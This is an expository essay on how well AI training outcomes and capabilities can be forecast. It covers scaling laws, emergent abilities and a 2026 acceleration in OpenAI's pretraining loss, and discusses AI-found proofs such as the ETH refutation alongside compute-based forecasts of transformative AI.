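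### One dam or a thousand

No goal determines the colour of a distant cell in Rule 30. If nobody finds a pattern, logical induction and the presumption of independence both give a probability of about one half. How useful this is depends on what the forecaster needs to know. Suppose 1,000 dams each open their gates if a different distant centre cell is black. If the cells behave like separate coin tosses, between 450 and 550 dams will almost certainly open. An insurer covering all of them could set a sensible price, but people living below any one dam would know only that they had about an even chance of a flood.

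If all 1,000 dams depended on the same cell, each gate would still open with a probability of one half, but they would all open or all stay shut. An insurer who didn't know about the shared cell would confidently expect about 500 floods, when there would be either 1,000 or none.

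## Whether large AI training runs can be forecast from small ones

A developer deciding whether to pay for a large training run wants to know what the finished model will be able to do, but has no model to examine yet.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a report for Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) doubt that theory can help much with such forecasts. They examine what a superintelligent AI, one more capable than large organisations of people, could and couldn't do. Complexity theory limits any such system, but the limits apply mostly to finding exact answers for the hardest inputs. Provably perfect chess, for example, would require searching far more positions than any computer could examine, but chess programs beat every human player because good approximations are enough. Such theorems are therefore little help in predicting what AI will do in practice.

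A few theorems also rule out good approximations, which makes them more informative. One concerns logic puzzles with many conditions, each of which holds if at least one of three yes-or-no statements is true. Random guessing satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that, unless P equals NP, no efficient method can guarantee noticeably more, even when some answer satisfies them all. But this is also a worst-case result, and programs do much better on most of the puzzles people want to solve.

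Genewein and colleagues suspect that, for many tasks, working out how good an approximation can be and how much computing it takes may itself be computationally irreducible. If so, the only way to learn how well an approximate method performs would be to find it and run it.

### Kolmogorov's structure function

They support this suspicion with the structure function, which Andrey Kolmogorov proposed in the 1970s. It measures how well programs of limited length can describe a particular string of bits. Each program describes a set of strings that includes the particular one. A smaller set is a better description because picking out the right string from it takes fewer bits. For each program length, the structure function gives the number of bits still needed to identify the string after the best description of that length. In the words of *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, it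 determines "the best-fitting model at every model-complexity level".

The first 1,000 cells of Rule 30's centre column belong to the set of all 1,000-bit strings. A very short program can describe that set, but it leaves 1,000 bits missing. A program that also specifies the number of black cells, 481, is about ten bits longer and leaves about 994 missing. Silva's 74.5-bit program for the column, plus about ten bits for the number 1,000, describes a set containing only those 1,000 cells, so no bits are missing. Unless someone finds a useful description in between, the curve stays almost flat until about 85 bits and then drops to zero, and the flat part gives no sign that the drop is coming.

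Nikolai Vereshchagin and Paul Vitányi proved in 2004 that the curve can have almost any shape that never rises, depending on the string, and that no program can compute it for every string. Trying all programs from the shortest upwards doesn't solve this, because some never stop and no method can always tell which. Compressing data and predicting it are essentially the same task, so Genewein and colleagues infer that the abilities of very general AI systems are unpredictable in the same way.

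This inference is open to an objection that Genewein and colleagues raise against other hardness theorems. The result covers every possible string, and most strings are nothing like the text, code and measurements that AI systems learn from. Real data may have much smoother curves. Genewein and colleagues say only that the problem "may be" irreducible in many cases of interest, and they recommend that forecasters measure first and use theory as a supplement. Their best example of this approach is the scaling law, whose record can be checked.

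### A scaling law with numbers

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains a model's loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". If that probability is one half, the loss for that token is −ln(1/2), or 0.69. If it is one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over all the tokens in a test text.

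A scaling law relates this loss to the number of parameters p and the number of training tokens d. The most widely used form is

L(p, d) = E + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since no model can predict every word. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. A training run takes about 6 × p × d FLOP.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to more than 400 training runs. They got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. For a model with 700 million parameters and 14 billion tokens, the formula gives

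1.69 + 0.400 + 0.592 = 2.682.

A model with a hundred times as many parameters and a hundred times as much data needs 10,000 times the compute. Its predicted loss is

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936.

The geometric average of the probabilities that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from about 7% to about 14%. If the developer splits compute optimally between parameters and data, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor.

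The loss floor is the hardest part of the formula to estimate, because every model in the sample has a loss well above it. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered much of the original data from a chart, refitted the formula and got a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69. For a model with 7 trillion parameters trained on 140 trillion tokens, the original constants predict a loss of 1.75, which no model of any size could reach under the refitted formula.

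*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found the same difficulty in a controlled setting. The researchers fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. The forecasts were good only after extensive tuning of hyperparameters, the settings, such as learning rate, chosen before training. When the researchers tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, one was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Much longer extrapolations failed even with good tuning. Laws fitted to separate samples of 128 runs at each size agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, because their estimates of the floor differed widely.

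Assumptions about the floor can change a practical decision. The same researchers compared two versions of the transformer that differ in where they rescale intermediate results. The extrapolation favoured one version at very large sizes if each had its own floor, but the other if both shared one. They relied on the comparison at sizes near those they had tested and chose that other version. Small runs take little enough compute to make such checks worthwhile, since one run with a billion parameters uses as much as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

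A bad extrapolation from small training runs led developers across the industry to train large models on too little text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, concluded that developers with more compute should increase parameters much faster than data. Two years later Hoffmann's team found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the disagreement to choices that matter most in small models, such as how to count parameters.

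### The GPT-4 forecasts of 2023

The best-known successful forecast is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI trained smaller models by the same method, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a curve to their losses, with the curve levelling off at a minimum. Shortly after the large run began, and without using any of its partial results, OpenAI used the curve to forecast GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code, which was not in the training data. The actual loss was very close to the forecast.

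Forecasting GPT-4 from small runs counts as a shortcut, because even 20 runs at the largest permitted size would have used only 0.2% of GPT-4's compute. But the forecast gives only a single average. Nobody could have used the small runs to work out GPT-4's parameters or its answer to a particular question.

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. It set aside the 15 hardest and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It then extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate in each group from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was accurate. Forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

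The same report describes a test on which simple extrapolation would have given the wrong forecast. In the test, called hindsight neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible when it was made, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 got almost every question right.

These forecasts show that it is possible to predict the loss of a run 10,000 times larger than any in the sample, at least when the training method stays the same. They don't show how often the forecasting method works, because OpenAI made the forecasts, checked them and chose which to publish.

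### Sudden jumps in ability

Loss is comparatively easy to forecast because it averages over a huge number of tokens, but a particular ability may affect very few of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 0.1 as it learns arithmetic. That lowers its overall loss by about 0.0003, which is too little to notice on a chart.

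In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, collected tasks on which models scored no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved rapidly. They called these abilities emergent, meaning that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. The following year Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo at Stanford replied that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers.

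Consider a sum whose answer has ten digits, and suppose that the model's errors on different digits are independent. The score for a completely correct answer then rises much more abruptly than the score for each digit:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exactly correct answer, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, the jumps they examined became gradual improvements.

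The choice of scoring rule doesn't explain every sudden jump in performance. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's loss fell below a threshold, even when they used smoother measures such as the Brier score. Lourie, Hu and Cho also note in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) that some improvements remain "stubbornly emergent" under other scoring rules.

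Even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right, their argument only partly solves the forecaster's problem. Users usually need the whole answer to be correct, so for them the jump is real. A forecaster can predict the score for single digits and raise it to the tenth power to get the score for a ten-digit answer, but this magnifies errors. If the forecast is 95% per digit and the truth is 90%, the predicted score for whole answers is 60% instead of 35%. The forecaster also has to identify the right partial score before the jump happens, which is easy for digits but much harder for a task like finding a flaw in a cipher.

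For multiple-choice tests, forecasting the probability of the correct option is not enough, because the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong ones, as Schaeffer and other colleagues described in later work. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 4% and the most likely wrong option 5%, with the rest spread over other text. A larger model that gives the correct option 8% will get the question right if it gives that wrong option 7%, but not if it gives it 9%.

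### How often task forecasts succeed

Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Samir Gadre and colleagues. On 18 of them (39%), scores improved smoothly as loss fell, following a simple curve closely enough that a forecaster could extend it. On the other 28, scores jumped, got worse with scale, changed direction, fluctuated too much or showed no trend.

Small changes in an experiment could also alter the pattern. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had used, and on three of them the trends clearly differed between the groups. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean curve in the other's. The groups had used different numbers of answer choices, among other things. In another case, no trend was visible because the tested models' losses were too similar.

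The 39% figure is the share of tasks with regular curves, not the share of forecasts that came true. It also comes from fairly small models, with at most about 7 billion parameters, and some of the jumps might look smoother under better scoring. But it is a useful corrective to the single coding score that OpenAI published. Gadre and colleagues had more success predicting the error rate averaged over a selection of tasks, using runs with a twentieth of the compute. Irregularities on separate tasks partly cancel in an average, so a forecaster may know roughly how capable a model will be overall without knowing which tasks it will be able to do.

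Other researchers report better results on specific tasks. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) adds prompt length to the formula, since a model often does better when it sees more worked examples. The formula accurately described the scores of modified Llama-2 models and held over a thousandfold range of training compute. This was partly a fit to existing models, which is easier than a forecast.

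*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) forecasts with a neural network instead of a formula. The network learned from the training histories of publicly available models. Given a model's scores so far and its losses on individual tokens, it predicted later scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked on types of model it had not seen. Still, an average error of about two points could mean errors of one point on 60 tasks and 12 points on the other six, which might be the tasks that matter.

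General-purpose AI models are not yet good at this kind of forecast. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) gave them the early part of a run and asked how it would continue. When progress had flattened, they tended to predict gains that did not occur. Given only the curve, GPT-5.6 Sol forecast an improvement of more than 1% in 81% of these cases and Claude Opus 5 in 85%, compared with 25% for LC-PFN, a small network built to extend learning curves.

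Based on the 2026 experiments with small models, Lourie and colleagues argue that when the training data stay the same, models with equal loss have about the same abilities, whatever their size or design. If so, any change that reaches a given loss with less compute also reaches the matching abilities with less compute, and a developer can choose between designs without knowing what those abilities are. But this doesn't let anyone predict what a model with a lower loss than any before it will be able to do.

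The rule may also have exceptions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites experiments by Hong Liu and colleagues in which models with nearly identical loss performed quite differently on tasks. It adds that most forecasting methods need either a family of models trained at several sizes or scores from many other models, and a developer trying a new design often has neither.

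### The break in OpenAI's loss in 2026

All these methods extrapolate from models trained in a similar way. In November 2026 OpenAI released data that show what can happen when the training differs. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should use loss as a common measure of progress, and gives figures for OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them all on the same code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training.

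overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Most of the fall came late. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had nearly the same loss.

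METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. A forecast that started from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 in March 2023 and assumed the slower rate would have predicted a loss of 0.76 in about 2030, but OpenAI reached it in 2026.

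Part of the pattern might come from the measurements. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens, starting with GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict. A text that once had 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.91 might now have 95 with an average of 0.96, even if the model predicts the whole text equally well. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the change could have hidden some progress after GPT-4 and made the early line too flat. The change would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

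If the break is real, it doesn't refute scaling laws, because a scaling law predicts loss from compute, parameters and data for one training method, while METR's lines show loss against the date. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that chart, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

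Because the floor is unknown, it is difficult to divide the improvement even roughly between more compute and better methods. Suppose the loss stood at 0.88 at the break and fell by 0.156 over the next year, and suppose it depends on compute as in Hoffmann's formula. If the floor is zero, a roughly fourfold increase in compute would produce that fall. With a floor of 0.5 it would take about a 30-fold increase, and with a floor of 0.6 about 200-fold. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so the new pace requires no better methods if the floor is zero but enormous improvements if it is 0.6. Zero is certainly too low, because programmers choose many names and comments in their code arbitrarily, but nobody knows how far above zero the floor is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki himself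 lists the unknown floor among the weaknesses of the measure.

One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) recalls that OpenAI had failed for about two years to scale up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. In this explanation, the company fixed its problems, applied its accumulated improvements all at once and then made larger runs with chips it already had. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, but thinks it should be the default explanation. That seems reasonable, since it requires no unusual speed-up in research. If it is right, the steep fall should slow down once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas a lasting speed-up in research would keep it going.

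In either case, someone using only the public trend would have missed the change. OpenAI's researchers were in a better position, because they could run small experiments with the new methods and fit a new curve before the large run. Such improvements can be large. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At about half the compute of the first GPT model, better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. A scaling law fitted to the 2019 recipe would not have predicted either gain, even if it was perfectly accurate for that recipe.

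Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach that range in five or six months at the rate METR measured after the break, or in roughly three to four years at the earlier rate. Forecasting what the capabilities will be is much harder. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Equal loss reliably indicates equal ability only while the training data stay the same, and OpenAI's data have probably changed a good deal since GPT-3.5.

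Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets rewarded for good results. Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but doesn't depend on what it learns later. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Lorica compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

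Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the effect in models whose parameters anyone can download. Among those that reason at length before answering, capability at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as it did for the best such models overall, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. He measured capability with an index that combines many tests into one score, the kind of measure that Genewein and colleagues recommend for forecasting. Even a perfect forecast of loss would not have predicted the progress made at a fixed loss.

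Reasoning models had already broken other trends. Epoch AI found that progress on three of its four measures of capability sped up around the time these models appeared, when developers were also using more reinforcement learning and giving models more computing time to answer. Progress on the fourth, based on a set of programming tests called WeirdML V2, followed a single straight line. Those tests allow only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that progress on them didn't speed up because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions.

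## Whether cost or missing ideas has been the limit in practice

In 2026, AI systems solved enough famous open problems to provide some evidence on whether the amount of computation required or missing ideas had been holding people back. One of those problems was a conjecture about how much computation a task requires.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The logic puzzles in Håstad's theorem are 3-SAT problems. Each has a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to find out whether any choice of values satisfies them all. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Over several decades researchers found much faster methods, the best of which needed about 1.307ⁿ steps, or roughly 400 billion for 100 variables.

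In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that such improvements must eventually stop. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that, for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on the hardest inputs with n variables. This is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, which would still allow an algorithm that takes 2 to the power √n steps. With 10,000 variables, that algorithm would need 2¹⁰⁰ steps, whereas 2ᶜⁿ is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ if c is 0.1.

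Researchers used ETH to argue that many other problems take a long time to solve. They translated 3-SAT into each one, so that a fast enough method for it would solve 3-SAT faster than ETH allows. One example in Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) is that, if ETH were true, checking every group of k people would be essentially the best way to find k people in a network who all know one another. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues estimate in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) that hundreds if not thousands of published lower bounds relied on the hypothesis.

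OpenAI and Anthropic both announced in late October 2026 that their models had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which says that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) time in the worst case, for some fixed c > 0. An internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The running time in OpenAI's paper is 2 to a power that grows like n log log n/√log n. Divided by n, that power shrinks towards zero, so no fixed c > 0 can be right.

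Both companies released proofs in Lean, but checking a proof by computer doesn't show that its definitions match the intended problem. Szeider therefore checked OpenAI's formal statement by hand in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. He found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH.

### Why 3-SAT is no cheaper in practice

The exponent shrinks very slowly. If the unknown constant in OpenAI's bound were 1, the new method would need 2 to the power 0.5n steps for a formula with n = 2²⁵⁶ variables, still more than the older methods' 2 to the power 0.386n. It would overtake them only at about 10¹⁶⁸ variables, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

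Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains why Anthropic's algorithm is slow. The algorithm turns a formula into a network in which every pair of nodes shares a string of bits, and a table at each node gives a number for every combination of its strings. The number of solutions is a sum over all possible strings. The algorithm rewrites this sum as a combination of easier ones, merges groups of nodes, and repeats these steps on the smaller network. Each extra level of recursion squares the number of nodes required and divides the exponent by about √2. With four nodes as the starting point, six levels divide the exponent by about eight but require a network of 4⁶⁴ nodes, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

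*AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own analysis, its algorithm beats brute force only on formulas with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. The threshold depends on the version of the algorithm and the kind of formula. For formulas with as many clauses (conditions) as variables, Majdoddin derives a threshold of about 10¹⁰¹⁹² clauses from the original proof. Working with Claude models, he had reduced this to about 10¹²⁶ by 30 October. He also proved that, in a simplified model of the computation required, no algorithm in a class that includes all the known constructions of this kind can help with general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm, too, tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

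Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, argues that complexity theory has lost touch with the practical problems it started from. He recalls that when Jack Edmonds wanted a way to describe a fast algorithm in 1965, he began with the dictionary meaning of "efficient", "adequate in operation". By that standard, the new 3-SAT algorithms aren't efficient at any problem size people will ever use. Both papers state plainly that nobody is meant to run the algorithms, so this isn't a criticism of the proofs.

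The refutation also left in place most of the supposed lower bounds on computing time for other problems. Fortnow points out that a conclusion drawn from ETH can be true even though ETH is false, and that OpenAI's algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem. Brunner and colleagues replace ETH with a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which the new algorithms don't contradict, and show that many of the old lower bounds survive with slightly smaller exponents. For example, ETH implied that the exponent for finding a route that visits every point of a flat network once must grow about as fast as √n, where n is the number of points. The older hypothesis gives n to any power below one half. For a million points, the exponent could be 986 instead of 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

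### What failed attempts are worth as evidence

Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, drafted a note in about 2024 on three such conjectures, all of which he called widely believed. One was ETH. Another was that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps, and the third was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of n points takes about n³. For each, he listed the many failed attempts to find a faster method, but warned that this was "not mathematical evidence". He published the note in the blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), after AI had refuted all three conjectures.

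Anthropic's new methods for the last two problems take about n¹·⁹⁹⁹² and n²·⁹⁹⁹⁵ steps. On a list of a billion numbers, the first method saves less than 2% of the work, ignoring constant factors. The list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for the method to halve the work.

The case that Rule 30 has no shortcut relies on evidence of the same kind. Wolfram's prize question concerns how the work of computing the nth cell grows as n increases without limit, and the events of October 2026 make forty years of failed attempts look like weaker evidence on that question. Those failures are still fairly good evidence that nobody will soon find a way to compute the trillionth cell with little work. A problem suspected to be hard can also turn out to be hard, as the proof that VP ≠ VNP showed a few weeks later.

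### Proofs that took a great deal of computing

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, where quantities such as the fluid's speed grow without limit. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can, for a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force. According to Sunehag, roughly 10,000 AI agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens in 88 hours, which is a century of agent time. OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

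On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, guiding the approach until Claude moved well ahead of him near the end. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. A version with 76,000 lines appeared five days later, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both by computer.

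Computing can replace an idea. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour, and that this first becomes impossible at 7,825. The proof was about 200 terabytes of checked cases, and it gives no reason why the colouring fails at 7,825 rather than at some other number.

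The proofs of 2026 look different, because people could shorten and reuse them. Within two days of OpenAI's announcement about ETH, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass gave an elementary proof in 18 pages (John D. Cook, 2026, *An elementary refutation of ETH*). They used ChatGPT extensively, but say the main ideas behind their constructions are their own. In this case, the computation had clearly produced an idea that people could understand and build on.

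This is harder to say of the Riemann proof. The reduction from 17 million lines to 76,000 suggests that most of the first version was not essential to the argument. But line count is a poor measure of ideas, since formal proofs spell out details that a mathematician would skip. Even the shorter version is far longer than anyone can take in quickly.

Days before the Navier–Stokes announcement, Terence Tao argued that mathematicians work on such problems mainly to develop understanding, and that a solution from an autonomous AI system with enormous computing power, whose workings outsiders could not see, would add almost nothing to mathematics. Sunehag suggests the more practical test of whether a proof gives readers methods that reduce their work on related problems. OpenAI's proof passed at least a weak version of this test, because a paper posted the next day built on it to prove a further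 result, and other researchers soon wrote a more accessible account of part of it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which announced the ETH result, describes such manuscripts as raw research data that experts still have to turn into understanding.

### Whether anyone foresaw which problems would fall

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. For nearly 80 years mathematicians had expected the best arrangements to look roughly like square grids, according to OpenAI's announcement, which Marcus (2026) quotes in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*. In remarks that accompanied the proof, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood said she believed the experts who studied the AI's solution would have found a counterexample themselves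 if they had spent the same amount of time looking for one.

If Wood is right, the idea was missing partly because looking for it seemed like too much work for a small chance of success. A mathematician who gives a path a 1% chance of success will rarely spend a year on it. A company that can explore a thousand such paths at once doesn't need to know in advance which will succeed, because it should expect about ten successes if the chances are independent.

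Nobody seems to have predicted which problems would be solved. According to Axios, OpenAI began its September effort after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and then set its new model to work on the remaining ones. Its announcement covered only Navier–Stokes. If OpenAI had known which problem was within reach, it would have had little reason to try the others.

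Testing an existing model could also mislead a forecaster. In 2016, Henry Yuen proved part of a result about quantum games and left a stronger version open. He recalls in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he tried GPT-5.5 on the problem and it made little progress. About a month later, OpenAI had a proof that starts where his paper stopped and uses tricks beyond his approach.

The published successes are also a poor guide to the odds of solving any given problem. OpenAI reported in the summer that it had solved ten problems for less than $2,000 each, and that none had seen progress on its main question for at least a decade. Willison (2026) notes that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If it solved one in twenty, each solution cost up to $40,000 once the failures are counted. If the number of failures were known, someone could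 estimate how many problems could be solved with a larger budget, though not which ones. Popper's and Deutsch's arguments about new ideas don't rule out that kind of forecast.

### The work of finding a shortcut

Finding an idea takes work, so a missing idea and the amount of computation required are not always separate obstacles. In 1988, the physicist and computer scientist Charles Bennett proposed a measure called logical depth that helps connect them. The logical depth of a string is the running time of the fastest program that produces it, counting only programs nearly as short as the shortest one that does.

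A billion zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A billion coin tosses are almost always shallow too, because no program is much shorter than one that stores and prints them. The first billion cells of Rule 30's centre column are deep if the rule has no shortcut, because the short program that produces them takes a long time to run. Bennett's example was an almanac listing the positions of the Moon and planets for every day of a century. It contains no more information than the laws of motion and one set of starting positions, but its owner doesn't have to repeat the calculation.

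Sunehag extends this from strings to abilities. He defines a system's grasp as its performance at each level of work, with the amount of outside information held fixed. A system with poor grasp may still succeed by doing much more work, which he calls grind. His term "work-reducing information" covers anything a system keeps that lowers the work of later tasks, such as a table, a theorem or a trained network. Obtaining this information also takes work, and he calls the least amount needed its acquisition depth.

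Whether a shortcut is worth finding depends on how often people will use it. Suppose a problem takes 1,000 hours to solve directly, and a new method would take 10,000 hours to find but reduce the time per problem to 100 hours. The method would save 900 hours per problem, so the total savings would exceed the time spent finding it at the twelfth problem. Rule 102's formula took a few lines of algebra to derive and replaces half a million updates with one. The ETH algorithm took only 14 million tokens to find, about one nine-thousandth of the Navier–Stokes total, but using it will never save even that much computation. It is valuable because of what researchers learned from it about 3-SAT.

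The size of a shortcut doesn't indicate how hard it was to find. Even if a shortcut for Rule 30 could be written in 100 bits, a blind search might have to test 2¹⁰⁰ candidates to find it. People avoid such searches by starting from earlier results, as OpenAI's model did with Yuen's paper. The token counts for the AI proofs therefore leave out most of the work behind those proofs, including the mathematics in the models' training data and the computing used in training.

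Sunehag cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research effort has risen across many industries while progress per unit of effort has fallen. Progress can still speed up if total effort grows fast enough, and companies can now buy research effort from AI by the token.

On this account, those who blame missing ideas are right that a good idea can remove almost all of the work, and Wolfram is right that finding out whether such an idea exists takes a great deal of computing. They can still disagree about Rule 30, where the search may never succeed because there may be no such idea.

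### Forecasts of AI from computing power

Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to express missing ideas as a need for more computing in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). To forecast when people could afford to train transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did), she first estimated how much computing this would take with 2020 methods. She then assumed that better methods would steadily lower the requirement while hardware became cheaper and budgets grew.

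Cotra started from biology. A human brain that does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would do 10²⁴ FLOP in its first billion seconds, or about 32 years. She used this as a low estimate of what training might take. Her high estimate was the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. For estimates in between, she assumed a neural network of roughly the brain's size and extrapolated how much training it would need. After weighting them all, she arrived at about even odds by 2050. In 2022 she moved that date to around 2040.

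It is too early to settle her forecast, but parts of it can be checked. GPT-4 used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 20 times her figure for a human lifetime, and did not transform the economy. This counts against her lowest estimate, to which she had given little weight. She also underestimated how quickly new ideas would reduce the computing needed. She assumed that better algorithms would halve it every two or three years, whereas Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about threefold a year, and perhaps sixfold for modern models. Over six years, halving every two and a half years cuts the computing needed by a factor of about 5, while a threefold annual improvement cuts it by a factor of 729.

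Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, explored the same question with a thought experiment. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), he supposed that the researchers of 2020 suddenly had a trillion times as much computing power (twelve orders of magnitude, or OOMs), and listed five projects they might attempt. One was to train a vastly larger successor to GPT-3 and organise many copies of it to work together, and another was to simulate the evolution of intelligence. He thought at least one of them would very probably produce transformative AI. If so, a much smaller increase might also be enough, and forecasters should take early dates more seriously.

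GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so the GPT-6 Astra run was some 3,000 times larger. If we count six years of threefold annual algorithmic improvement as extra computing, the increase is about two-million-fold, or a little over six of Kokotajlo's twelve orders of magnitude. Systems at that level already prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for over a century, and the 10,000 agents of the Navier–Stokes run closely resemble his organised copies. The evidence so far supports his view over the view that even twelve orders of magnitude might achieve little.

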